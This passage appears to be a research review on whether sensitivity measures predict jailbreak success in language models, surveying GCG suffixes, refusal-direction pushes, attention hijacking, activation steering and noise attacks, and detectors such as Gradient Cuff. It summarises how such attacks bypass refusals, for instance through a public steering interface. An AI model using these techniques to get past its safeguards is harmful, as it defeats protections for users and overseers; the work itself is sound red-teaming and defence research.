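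Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that flat regions may reflect general learned robustness rather than error correction. But an exponent above 2 is informative, because a Jacobian can't produce it systematically. To first order, the squared response to a perturbation v is |Jv|², and perturbations with equal responses form an ellipse. A tilted ellipse could raise or lower the exponent for one pair, but across 318 pairs the tilts should roughly cancel in the median.

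### Steering from one basin to another

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for borders between activations in the middle layers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sent a circle of activations through several layers and measured how fast the output moved as the angle around the circle changed. Real activations lay in basins where the output moved slowly, separated by barriers where it moved quickly. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually shared a single basin. The barrier between two real activations was higher than the barrier between two artificial ones in 94% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the model.

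The evidence that these basins correct errors is less direct. When the researchers inserted artificial activations, the length of these activations at first changed in unusual ways from layer to layer, but after more layers it grew more like that of real activations. This is consistent with the model pulling them back towards familiar regions, but activations could also grow at a normal rate without returning to one.

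Finlayson and colleagues propose that a steering vector works by moving the activation into another basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one basin for refusal and another for compliance. When they asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the activation of only the first response token into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer. An attacker would want to move the activation for a harmful request from the refusal basin to the compliance basin.

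In their larger test, they steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. A fixed vector can fall short of the Chinese basin or overshoot it, so for each token they scanned along the steering direction and stopped at the point in the next basin where the output changed most slowly. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the model output a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a fixed strength tuned on other text. Choosing the best strength for each token after seeing the results gave 3.9%. The basin's location is therefore useful for steering, but it doesn't fully determine the output.

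### A derivative can miss a nearby border

The adaptive method had to scan a whole path. A Jacobian describes only the immediate surroundings of one activation, and inside a flat region those surroundings may contain no sign of the border. Suppose the margin changes along one direction as

m(x) = 4 tanh((0.3 − x)/0.02) − 0.1x

The first term is a smooth step with its border at 0.3. The second is a slight slope that continues through the flat region. For each point, the table compares the true distance to a changed decision with the distance estimated from the margin and gain at that point.

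| Position x | Margin | Gain | Margin ÷ gain | True remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 3.98 | 0.14 | 29 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 3.92 | 5.4 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 0.28 | 3.02 | 84 | 0.036 | 0.02 |

At the starting point, the estimate is more than 130 times too large. The gain has barely changed two-thirds of the way to the border, and the estimate becomes useful only very close to it.

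Ranking two models by their derivatives can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose a second model has the same step, but located at 0.9, and a slope at the starting point of 0.5 instead of 0.1. Its estimated distance is then 8 instead of 40. Yet an attacker has to move its activation about 0.9 to change the decision, three times as far as in the first model. The margins don't show which model is harder to attack either, because they are equal at the start.

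The local Lipschitz constant avoids the overestimate if the search reaches the border, where the gain is about 200. But the resulting guarantee is only 4/200, or 0.02, for both models, so it does not distinguish them. The steep part may also be hard to find. Heimersheim and Mendel's random rotations had little effect up to about 40°, so random sampling close to an activation would probably find only low gains. Goodfellow's staircase has the same problem, but here ordinary training produces the flat steps.

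Derivatives may still show an attacker which way to go. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that second derivatives, which measure curvature, identify directions that reverse safety-trained behaviour, with no adversarial search needed. Real flat regions have slight slopes and curves that may point towards a border, but the direction alone does not give the distance to it.

### Flat regions and proportional responses

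A flat region can have a proportional response with a low gain, so the near-proportional response that Jaca and colleagues measured does not rule out flat regions. In the example above, the change in the margin is almost exactly proportional to x up to about 0.15. The experiments also cover very different ranges. Jaca and colleagues made tiny changes to one token's input vector and measured the effect in the middle layers, whereas Janiak and colleagues moved an activation from about 2% to 100% of the way to another and measured the effect at the final layer.

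"Flat" here means having a low gain compared with the rest of the path. Suppose two activations differ by 1 after the first layer and by 100 after the last. The average gain along the path between them is 100, so a stretch with a gain of 10 looks flat even though it amplifies perturbations tenfold. The early growth that Jaca and colleagues found is therefore compatible with flat regions.

Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise of two sizes to activations in LLaMA-2-7B. Noise equal to 1% of an activation's length grew relative to the residual stream when added in early layers, but shrank when added in middle and late ones. Noise equal to 0.01% grew relative to the stream when added in any of the layers they show. The stream itself grew by the same amount in both cases, so its growth can't explain why only the larger noise shrank.

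Jing and colleagues attribute the reversal to the model's nonlinear parts, which respond differently to larger changes. They reject a numerical explanation because the transition between the two patterns is smooth. But the relative effect of rounding would also shrink smoothly as the perturbation grew, and rounding in common 16-bit arithmetic can change a number by up to about 0.05%, more than the smaller perturbation. If the reversal is real, a Jacobian would overestimate how much 1% noise grows in the later layers and could still miss a border further away.

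Larger models may also respond more linearly near an activation. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that simple linear models approximate the local effects of perturbations better as language models grow. This is compatible with Janiak and colleagues' sharper borders, since a model can respond almost linearly within each region and still change abruptly between regions.

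### Does a wider region resist attack?

No study appears to have tested whether the width of a flat region predicts resistance to attack. The closest is *SALMAN* (2025), which ranks prompts by a different robustness score. Two established attacks succeeded more often, and took less time, on the 1% of harmful requests ranked least robust than on a random 1%. This suggests that some internal measures can identify easier targets, but the full set has only 520 requests, so each group contained about five.

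Testing width directly would require choosing a direction to measure it in. The relevant width is the distance to the nearest border beyond which the model complies, because an attacker will look for that border. The average width in random directions is easy to measure, but many of the borders it includes may be harmless, because crossing them only changes the wording of a refusal. A fair test would check whether the relevant width predicts attack success better than the margin does.

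## Whether sensitivity predicts the success of adversarial suffixes

No published study appears to compare a Jacobian norm, a local Lipschitz estimate or a Lyapunov exponent with the success of adversarial suffixes across models or prompts. The closest positive result comes from a method for detecting attack prompts. The best-tested predictors of success mainly measure the direction in which a suffix moves the model's activations, rather than sensitivity.

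Most of this research uses suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack that uses a model's gradients to search for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

### Why suffixes are a hard test

A suffix adds tokens where the prompt had none, so a researcher must fill those positions with placeholders before computing a Jacobian for them. Replacing a placeholder moves its vector all the way to another token's vector. If the two vectors have the same length and are at right angles, that distance is 1.4 times their length, and replacing 20 placeholders this way produces a total displacement of about 6.3 times the length of one vector. In GPT-2, by comparison, a random rotation reached the edge of an activation's flat region after moving the activation by 68% of its length.

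To first order, the effect of new tokens on the margin is a sum over positions:

change in margin ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ · (eᵢ′ − eᵢ)

Here eᵢ and eᵢ′ are the old and new vectors at position i, and gᵢ is the margin's gradient at that position. The formula leaves out curvature, which matters over such distances. It also leaves out every interaction between positions. Twenty tokens form 190 pairs, and attention combines information from all of them.

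The attacker is also limited to the directions that tokens provide, and the most sensitive direction may not match any of them. Suppose a model has 32,000 tokens whose vectors point in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The token closest to any given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.065 with it. This is a rough guide because real token vectors are not random, but two models with equal worst-case gains could still differ greatly in how much of that gain an attacker can reach with tokens.

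### Gradients during an attack

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) comes closest to measuring a Jacobian during suffix attacks. The researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder into one layer of a running model, so that later layers received a reconstruction built from a small number of features. Across six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the median success rate of GCG fell from 55% to 19%. For BEAST, an attack that searches without gradients, it fell from 19% to 10%.

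They also recorded the gradients that GCG used, as a matrix with one row for each of the 20 suffix tokens. The table gives averages over 218 pairs of attacks on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Ordinary model | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the gradient matrix | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Largest singular value ÷ second largest | 24.0 | 28.2 |
| Cosine similarity of successive gradients | 0.50 | 0.80 |
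| Loss that the attack tries to minimise | 0.82 | 1.08 |

The gradient was already concentrated in about two directions, and it became slightly more concentrated in the version that was harder to attack. But these figures measure the gradient's shape, not its size, so they do not show whether the gain rose or fell.

Saiyed and colleagues rule out gradient masking because gradients pass through the autoencoder and the BEAST attack does not need them. A slower search may still account for part of the effect, since GCG was evidently far from finished after 500 steps on the version with the autoencoder. Increasing the search to 1,500 steps raised the resulting suffixes' success rate against the ordinary Llama model from 24% to 64%.

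Total gain can build up over layers, so depth provides a clue, though a weaker one. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Llama models that can stop early and answer from an intermediate layer. GCG succeeded most often at full depth in both. In the Llama 2 model, the success rate on one set of 50 requests rose only from 36% at the earliest exit to 44% at full depth, a difference of four requests. In the Llama 3 model, nearly all of the vulnerability appeared in the later layers. An early exit also changes how well the model understands and answers a request, so neither result isolates the effect of amplification.

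### Gradient Cuff

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, use local sensitivity to detect attack prompts. They define the refusal loss of a prompt x as

φ(x) = 1 − p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model refuses. Despite its name, the refusal loss is high when the model complies. They estimate it by sampling ten answers and counting those that contain no stock phrase of refusal.

The detector first flags any prompt with a refusal loss below 0.5, which the model would usually refuse anyway. For each remaining prompt, it adds the same small random vector to every token's vector, samples ten more answers, and repeats this with nine other random vectors. It uses the changes in refusal loss to estimate the loss's gradient, and flags the prompt if the gradient's norm is above a threshold. Hu and colleagues set this threshold using ordinary user queries, so that the detector would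 flag at most 5% of them.

The gradient norm tends to be larger for malicious prompts because small changes easily make them fail. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) plots the refusal loss around 100 ordinary prompts and 100 GCG prompts for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The loss is flat and close to 1 around the ordinary prompts, since the model answers them with or without noise. Around the GCG prompts, it peaks at the exact prompt and falls quickly on all sides, plausibly because noise spoils the carefully chosen suffix but leaves the harmful request recognisable, so the model refuses it.

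The next table shows what the gradient step adds. The detection rates are averages over six kinds of attack, of which GCG is one.

| Model | Attacks flagged by first step | Attacks flagged by both steps | Ordinary queries flagged by first step | Ordinary queries flagged by both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 69.8% | 88.3% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 29.6% | 74.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% |

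In both models, the gradient step detected just over 60% of the attacks that the first step had missed. Of GCG attacks alone, the full method detected 98.8% on Llama 2 and 89.2% on Vicuna. The false-alarm rates come from a test set of only 100 queries.

### A vulnerable model or a prompt near the boundary

Much of this signal may only show that the model is undecided, like the gain at the probabilities in small classifiers. If φ is a logistic function of some underlying score z, then

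∇φ = φ(1 − φ) ∇z

The factor φ(1 − φ) is about 0.001 for a prompt that the model answers 99.9% of the time and 0.21 for one that it answers 70% of the time. The second prompt therefore has a gradient about 210 times as large, even if the score z is equally sensitive at both.

Sampling noise has a similar effect. If the chance of compliance is 0.7 both with and without the random vector, two averages of ten answers will still typically differ by about 0.2. Dividing by the method's step size of 0.02 turns this difference into an apparent slope of about 10, although the true slope is zero. A prompt that the model always answers produces no such noise. Chen's plots show that the peaks are real, but the individual estimates must mix real slopes with this noise. It would be useful to test the detector without any gradient, raising the first step's cut-off of 0.5 until it flags as many ordinary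 queries as the full method does.

The random steps are not tiny. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, each step has a length of about 1.3, and the detector adds it to every token. Steps of this size help detection because they can cross the edge of a narrow region that an exact derivative would miss. They also make the result an average slope over some distance rather than a local gain.

Gradient Cuff measures how easily noise turns compliance back into refusal, whereas an attacker needs to turn refusal into compliance. A well-trained model almost always refuses a harmful request without a suffix, so the request has a refusal loss near zero and a small gradient, whether or not a suffix for it is easy to find. A model that never refused anything would have a refusal loss of 1 everywhere and a gradient of zero. By this measure it would be the least sensitive model possible, yet anyone could exploit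 it. The method therefore supports the claim that successful attack prompts often lie where the model is sensitive, but not the claim that sensitive models or requests are easier to attack.

Attacks can succeed outside such places. Hu and colleagues tested versions of three attacks that also tried to avoid detection. On Vicuna, detection of GCG fell only from 89.2% to 88.0%, but detection of PAIR, which has a language model rewrite the request in ordinary prose, fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. On Llama 2, detection of PAIR did not fall.

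Chen, one of the method's three inventors, compared it with other defences in 2026, again on Vicuna-7B. Gradient Cuff and a later method from the same group, Token Highlighter, offered the best balance between blocking attacks and preserving the quality of ordinary answers. Gradient Cuff required a lot of computation, because it may need 110 sampled answers for one query. Token Highlighter uses gradients to measure how strongly each token affects the probability of an agreeable opening, then shrinks the vectors of the most influential tokens. Chen rates it the most computationally efficient option. Its success suggests that gradients can locate the parts of a prompt that carry an attack. However, Vicuna-7B dates from 2023, and this comparison does not show whether attacks on current models have equally narrow peaks.

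Attacks may be detectable without perturbations. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that attack prompts produce a steady trend in the model's uncertainty from token to token. This trend is clearest in the intermediate layers and fades in the last one. The average level of uncertainty distinguishes attack prompts from ordinary ones poorly.

### The direction of the change

A gain measures how far activations move but not in which direction. The refusal direction is a good candidate for the direction that matters for refusals. It is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, measured at the last token in a chosen layer. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in earlier work that adding this vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

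Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether it predicts which suffixes work. They took 100 harmful requests and used GCG to produce 100 suffixes for each, or 10,000 suffixes per model, for four models. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 trials per model. For each trial they measured three things:

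- alignment, which is the dot product of the refusal direction with the request's activation before adding the suffix
- push, which is how much the suffix reduces that dot product
- orthogonal shift, which is the length of the remaining change, at right angles to the refusal direction

The refusal direction is only one of thousands, so the orthogonal shift probably accounts for most of the total movement. Comparing that shift with the push therefore comes close to testing directly whether the size of a change or its direction better predicts a suffix's success.

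Ball and colleagues fitted logistic regressions that allowed for some requests being easier to attack and some suffixes being stronger in general. The table shows their coefficients as odds ratios. A value of 13 means that the odds of success are 13 times as high when the measure is one standard deviation higher, and values below 1 mean that the odds are lower.

| Model | Push alone | Orthogonal shift alone | Push, combined | Orthogonal shift, combined | Alignment, combined |
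|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 13 | 4.2 | 21 | 1.3 | 0.28 |
| Vicuna-13B | 18 | 1.1 | 32 | 0.46 | 0.008 |
| Llama-2-7B | 35 | 13 | 37 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.84 (not significant) |

On its own, a large orthogonal shift is associated with success in every model. After controlling for the push away from refusal, this effect shrinks sharply and changes sign in two of the four models. Suffixes that move activations a long way also tend to move them away from refusal, which seems to explain most of the apparent effect of size. Measuring only the total movement would therefore make sensitivity appear to predict exploitability.

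Alignment shows the reverse pattern. Alone, it significantly predicted success only for Vicuna, but in the combined regression it lowered the odds of success in three models. This makes sense if success depends on the activation's final position along the refusal direction. That position is the alignment minus the push, so the two should have opposite effects, and higher alignment should require a larger push.

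The three measures and their interactions accounted for 69% of the variation in success on Qwen, 59% on Llama 2, 50% on Vicuna and 19% on Llama 3.2. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the suffix's original request accounted for less than 5% in every model. Some suffixes failed on their original request but worked on others.

The pattern held when suffixes from Llama 3.2 were used against Qwen. There were too few successes with Qwen's suffixes against Llama 3.2 to find any significant effect.

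This is strong evidence about suffixes within a model, but the push can only be measured once a suffix exists. Ball and colleagues also standardised each measure separately for each model, so the coefficients cannot show which model is easier to attack. Their causal tests gave smaller effects. When they reworded requests, higher alignment correlated only weakly with lower attack success (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). Making the search favour a larger push raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and favouring it too strongly lowered the rate.

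### Attention to the suffix

A suffix can affect the answer only if later tokens attend to it. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced this effect to the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's request and the model's answer. They blocked these tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful GCG attacks on Gemma-2-2B, and nearly all the attacks failed. Most still failed when they also forced the answer to begin with an agreeable phrase, so the suffix does more than produce a compliant opening.

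To measure how strongly a suffix dominates, let y be the output of a layer's attention at the last template token, and let c be the part of y that comes from the suffix. The suffix's share is

share = (c · y) / |y|²

and the shares of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten attacks, while the harmful request's own contribution almost disappeared.

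Ben-Tov and colleagues then compared 350 suffixes. Those with a higher average share worked on more of the harmful requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The correlation remained when they measured the share only in attempts the model refused, so it is not just a by-product of success. There was no correlation in the first and last layers.

To weaken this mechanism, the researchers took the 1% with the highest attention scores among the contributions to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their size. On sets of attacks chosen to succeed 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about 2 percentage points. The suffixes came from searches against the unprotected models, so the results don't show how well the defence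 would work against an attacker who knew about it.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, connects these findings with the refusal direction. Attention sinks are tokens that receive far more attention than others, and suffix tokens often become sinks. In relative terms, amplifying their influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. The paper traces the effect to changes along the refusal direction that build up over the layers, which suggests that the shift in attention and the push along the refusal direction are parts of one process. *Attention Slipping* (2025) describes the same shift in attention, which moves away from the harmful part of the prompt during an attack, and finds that defences work to the extent that they bring it back.

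Size does matter, since the share measures how large the suffix's contribution is at one position, but a local gain may miss that particular contribution. The derivative of an attention weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 and about 0.05 when a is 0.95. An attention head that already gives almost all its weight to the suffix therefore responds very little to further small changes in the scores.

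### Model size, benchmark scores and behaviour

Predictors that use no derivatives have been tested across many models, whereas gain has not. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, attacked 59 models of up to about 5 billion parameters in 12 ways, including plain harmful requests. Model size had almost no correlation with average attack success (+0.11, not significant). Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated negatively with the success of plain requests (−0.71) but positively with the success of Crescendo (+0.54), which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns. More capable models recognise plain harmful requests more often, but they can also follow a complicated attack.

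Even among suffix attacks, the ranking of models depends on the attack. GCG succeeded on 70% of requests to Qwen3-4B and 13% of those to MiniCPM-2B. PEZ, another gradient-based suffix attack, succeeded on 21% and 44%, respectively. No single sensitivity score per model could predict both results, because the order is reversed. A further round of training on human preferences raised GCG's success on MiniCPM-2B from 13% to 50% without changing the model's size or design.

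The most accurate predictions of susceptibility across models come from the models' answers. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sent the same prompts to 79 models and converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. Models with similar answers sit close together on a map built from these vectors, so a new model's susceptibility can be estimated from its neighbours. The attacks were single prompts, not optimised suffixes.

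Helm and colleagues tried to identify the most susceptible quarter of the models. They scored their predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0.25 for random guesses. With 5 prompts, the map scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for counting how many of the 5 attacks worked. With 50 prompts, a weighted average of the two methods scored 0.94, but the count received 84% of the weight and did nearly as well by itself. A sensitivity score would therefore have to improve on trying a few dozen attacks, which takes little effort. Harmless prompts were also about as informative for the map as a typical category of harmful ones, so the way a model answers in general is some evidence of how susceptible it is.

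The researchers repeated the test on a single model, Gemma-3-4B, with 100 different system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's text. Depending on the prompt, 22% to 80% of attacks succeeded. All 100 versions had the same weights, so any score computed from the weights alone, such as a product of layer norms, would have predicted the same vulnerability for each.

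## Whether sensitivity predicts the success of activation-level attacks

A suffix can only produce activations that some string of tokens can produce. An attacker who can write to the activations directly can push them in any direction, including the one the model is most sensitive to, which a Jacobian can identify. Gain should therefore predict the success of activation-level attacks better than that of suffix attacks. But the main experiment used perturbations so large that a local gain may not describe their effect, and its sensitivity probe measures an attack's effect only after the attack. As with suffixes, the best predictor so far that is measured in advance is a direction rather than a gain.

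### Who can change activations

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can change its activations, but they can also retrain it, so an activation-level attack adds little to what they can already do. Access to activations matters more when someone else runs the model. Fort (2023) names two such cases in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. Some retrieval systems insert documents into the model as vectors instead of text, and some multimodal models place image vectors between the text tokens. An attacker who supplies only the image is limited to vectors that the image encoder can produce.

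A provider may also sell this access. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*The Rogue Scalpel*, 2025) bypassed a production model's refusals through a public interface for adding steering vectors. In a fourth case, the developer steers the model for harmless reasons and the attacker only writes prompts.

### One layer at a time

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on 100 harmful requests. In each trial, they added noise to the activations of a single layer before each generated token, and another language model judged the answer. The models had 28 to 80 layers each, which made 43,200 trials in total.

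The any-layer success rate is the share of requests for which the attack worked in at least one layer. The peak-layer success rate is the share for which it worked in the single most vulnerable layer. The noise was either random or guided by the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer.

| Model | Any layer, random | Any layer, guided | Peak layer, random | Peak layer, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
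| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 96% | 100% | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, safety-trained | 89% | 100% | 45% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 99% | 99% | 69% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety-trained | 96% | 99% | 41% | 82% |

The safety-trained models very rarely complied without a perturbation, but with one they failed almost as often as the base models on the any-layer measure. A model's behaviour on ordinary prompts therefore poorly predicts how it behaves once someone perturbs its activations.

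### Whether the perturbation is small

Gu and colleagues describe their perturbations as small. However, they rescale the noise until its coordinates have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as those of the activation h. The squared length of a vector with d coordinates is d times the sum of its squared mean and its variance, so for the rescaled noise δ′

|δ′|² = d(μ² + σ²) = |h|²

The perturbation has the same length as the activation. If μ is close to zero, random noise is nearly at right angles to h, and the sum points about 45° away from the original direction. The normalisation step before the next block removes the extra length but keeps this rotation. In GPT-2, random rotations had little effect up to about 40°, so noise of this size could be just enough to carry an activation out of a flat region. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it shows how random noise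 could often succeed even where the local gain is low.

Korznikov and colleagues added random directions, with lengths between 0.25 and 2 times the average activation length, to the activations of models that complied with none of the harmful requests without this change. On one request, Llama-3.1-8B needed a length of 2 to reach 18% compliance. Falcon3-7B peaked at 3% with a length of 0.75, and larger perturbations made its answers incoherent. Across 100 requests, with a length of 0.75 in the middle layer, Llama complied in 4.6% of trials. Its accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by less than 1%.

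For the same safety-trained Llama model, Gu and colleagues report a success rate of 41% at the best layer, about nine times as high. Besides picking the best layer, they used somewhat longer noise vectors and different requests. The judges may also explain part of the gap. When Korznikov's judge marked an answer as harmful, human raters agreed 94% of the time. Gu's judge agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test answers. Success under random noise depends heavily on how researchers measure it, so figures from different studies are not comparable.

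### Why the headline rates are high

The any-layer rate gives the attacker one try per layer, which inflates it for deeper models. If an attack worked 5% of the time in each layer, independently, it would succeed in at least one layer on 76% of requests in a model with 28 layers and on 98% in one with 80. The true inflation is smaller because an attack that fails on a request in one layer tends to fail on it in others. Factors other than depth matter too. Llama-2-13B-Chat has 40 layers, more than most of the models tested, yet it had the lowest rates on both measures.

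Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly marked 3% of safe answers as harmful, again with independent errors, a model with 28 layers would seem to fail on 57% of requests even if no attack succeeded. The low rates for unperturbed models suggest that the judge rarely misclassifies a plain refusal, but perturbed answers may be harder to judge correctly.

Korznikov and colleagues found the same effect with real data. They steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, most of which had nothing to do with safety. The average feature made Llama comply with fewer than 5 of the 100 harmful requests, but 817 of the features made it comply with at least one.

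The peak-layer rate is less inflated but noisier. Gu and colleagues repeated the random attack on Llama-3.1-8B with three random seeds. The rates were 42%, 56% and 65% for the safety-trained version and 66%, 60% and 55% for the base version, so which version has the higher rate depends on the seed. For the safety-trained version, guided noise has a 41-point advantage over random noise, which would shrink to 17 points with the random attack's best seed.

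Gu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.8 across models between the any-layer rate and the peak-layer rate. This is not evidence that sensitivity predicts success, because neither rate measures sensitivity. A positive correlation is unsurprising, since both rates come from the same trials and the any-layer rate can never be lower than the peak-layer rate.

### The likelihood probe

Their actual measure of sensitivity is the negative log-likelihood of the answer y that the unperturbed model gave to a prompt x:

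−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A higher value means the model has become less likely to give its original, safe answer. On average, the value rose when Gu and colleagues added random noise, and rose more when they added guided noise. Guided noise also succeeded more often than random noise in most cases.

This shows that the probe rises when attacks succeed, which is nearly unavoidable, since a model that now explains how to commit a crime has become less likely to produce its earlier refusal. The probe also rises when the model merely rewords the refusal, so a high value doesn't establish that safety has failed. And because the researchers measured it with the full perturbation already in place, anyone with the measurement could simply read the model's answer instead. To test prediction, they would have to measure the probe under a much smaller perturbation, then check whether the requests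 or layers where it rises most steeply are the ones that fail under a large one.

One of their comparisons comes close to such a test. They computed a second guided perturbation from a refusal instead of a harmful answer. According to their formula, this perturbation should make the refusal less likely, to first order. Yet its peak-layer rate was lower than that of random noise in three of the four models, including safety-trained Qwen, where it was 28% compared with 45% for noise. The perturbation computed from a harmful answer worked best, although the same formula implies that it should make that answer less likely. Both results would make sense if the experiment used the opposite sign from the printed formula. If the formula is correct, the gradient predicts the wrong direction of change for perturbations this large. Until someone establishes which explanation is right, the comparison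 can't count as evidence for or against local sensitivity.

Gu and colleagues also plotted the probe for perturbations of increasing size, using 20 samples and a 3-billion-parameter base model. The probe changed much more sharply along the guided direction than along a random one. This confirms that direction matters, but it doesn't show that the probe can identify vulnerable requests or models.

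### Vulnerable layers

Successful attacks cluster in certain layers, though not always in a narrow band. On a benchmark that Gu and colleagues built from successful attacks, safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B peaked at layer 17 of 32 with a rate of 35%, and the reported rates on either side were the same. Safety-trained Qwen-2.5-7B had a sharper peak, with 36% at layer 14 of 28 and 20% and 30% on either side. In all three pairs of models on this benchmark, the safety-trained version peaked earlier than the base version. Gu and colleagues used these layer profiles to design a training defence.

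Korznikov and colleagues found nearly the same location in Llama-3.1-8B. Random steering worked best at layer 16 and much less well in late layers.

If amplification determined success, the earliest layers should be the best targets, because the 1% noise that Jing and colleagues added to LLaMA-2-7B grew relative to the residual stream only when it entered in early layers. Korznikov and colleagues propose instead that the model works out whether to refuse in its middle layers, so noise there disrupts the decision as it forms. This seems plausible, but separating the two explanations would require measuring amplification and attack success in the same layers of the same model.

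### Fort's scaling law

An older line of work asked how much of a model's output an attacker can dictate. In 2023, Fort optimised perturbations to the vectors of the first few tokens so that the model would continue with an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. The longest sequence that succeeded half the time, t_max, grew in proportion to the number of token positions a that the attacker controlled:

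t_max = κa

The constant κ is the attack multiplier, the number of output tokens that an attacker can control by changing the activations at one position. Controlling only half of the dimensions halved t_max, as did requiring the same perturbation to work on two prompts.

Fort explained this by counting bits. A vector of d numbers with p bits each contains dp bits, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂ V bits. The attack resistance is the number of input bits the attacker must control for each output bit:

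χ = dp / (κ log₂ V)

For the smallest Pythia model, d is 512, p is 16, V is about 50,000 and κ is 24.2, which gives a resistance of about 22. If resistance is the same for all models, κ must grow in proportion to d.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) later tested much the same relation while studying text compression in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They optimised a single input vector until the model reproduced a given text with at least 99% of its tokens correct. The last column shows their results for random words.

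| Model | Dimensions | Attack multiplier | Attack resistance | Tokens recovered from one vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 22 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 | 139 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 | – |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 | – |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | – | – | 316 |

The later results support the first part of the law. Capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 of them. The two studies' figures are also close for two of the three Pythia models that both measured this way. Kuratov and colleagues found the same irregularity as Fort, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model holding less natural text than the 1.4-billion one.

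The evidence that resistance is constant is weaker. Fort's own values range from 15 to 49. Among the four models in the table with 2,048 dimensions, Phi-1's multiplier is a third of Pythia-1.4B's, and Llama-3.2-1B recovers more than twice as many tokens as Pythia-1.4B. The number of dimensions sets a limit, and the model's training evidently affects how close an attacker can get to that limit.

Fort also tried replacing tokens in the smallest Pythia model. It took about eight replaced tokens to force one output token, whereas changing the activations at one position could force 24. Most of that difference arises because activations give the attacker more bits to control. Per bit, tokens controlled the output more efficiently, with a resistance of about 8, compared with 22 for activations.

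These results do not measure gain, because Fort did not limit the size of the perturbations. If a model responded half as strongly to every change in its input vectors, an attacker could double the perturbation and dictate just as many tokens, within the limits of numerical precision. The attack multiplier therefore measures how many independent choices an attacker can impose, not the size of the change each one requires, which is what gain describes. Fort's targets were also random tokens, so the law provides little evidence about how easily an attacker can make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

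### Steering vectors and the refusal direction

Steering vectors provide the clearest case of a measurement that predicts an attack's success in advance. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) showed why this matters even when attackers have no access to activations. The researchers steered three chat models towards goals a developer might choose, such as refusing fewer harmless requests or producing valid JSON, a structured data format. Steering for fewer refusals cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, but it also made all three models easier to attack through prompts alone, with success rates of nearly 99% in some cases. The researchers attribute this to a smaller "safety margin", because the steering moves harmful requests closer to where the model represents harmless ones. On this account, steering reduces the distance to the boundary without necessarily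 changing the gain.

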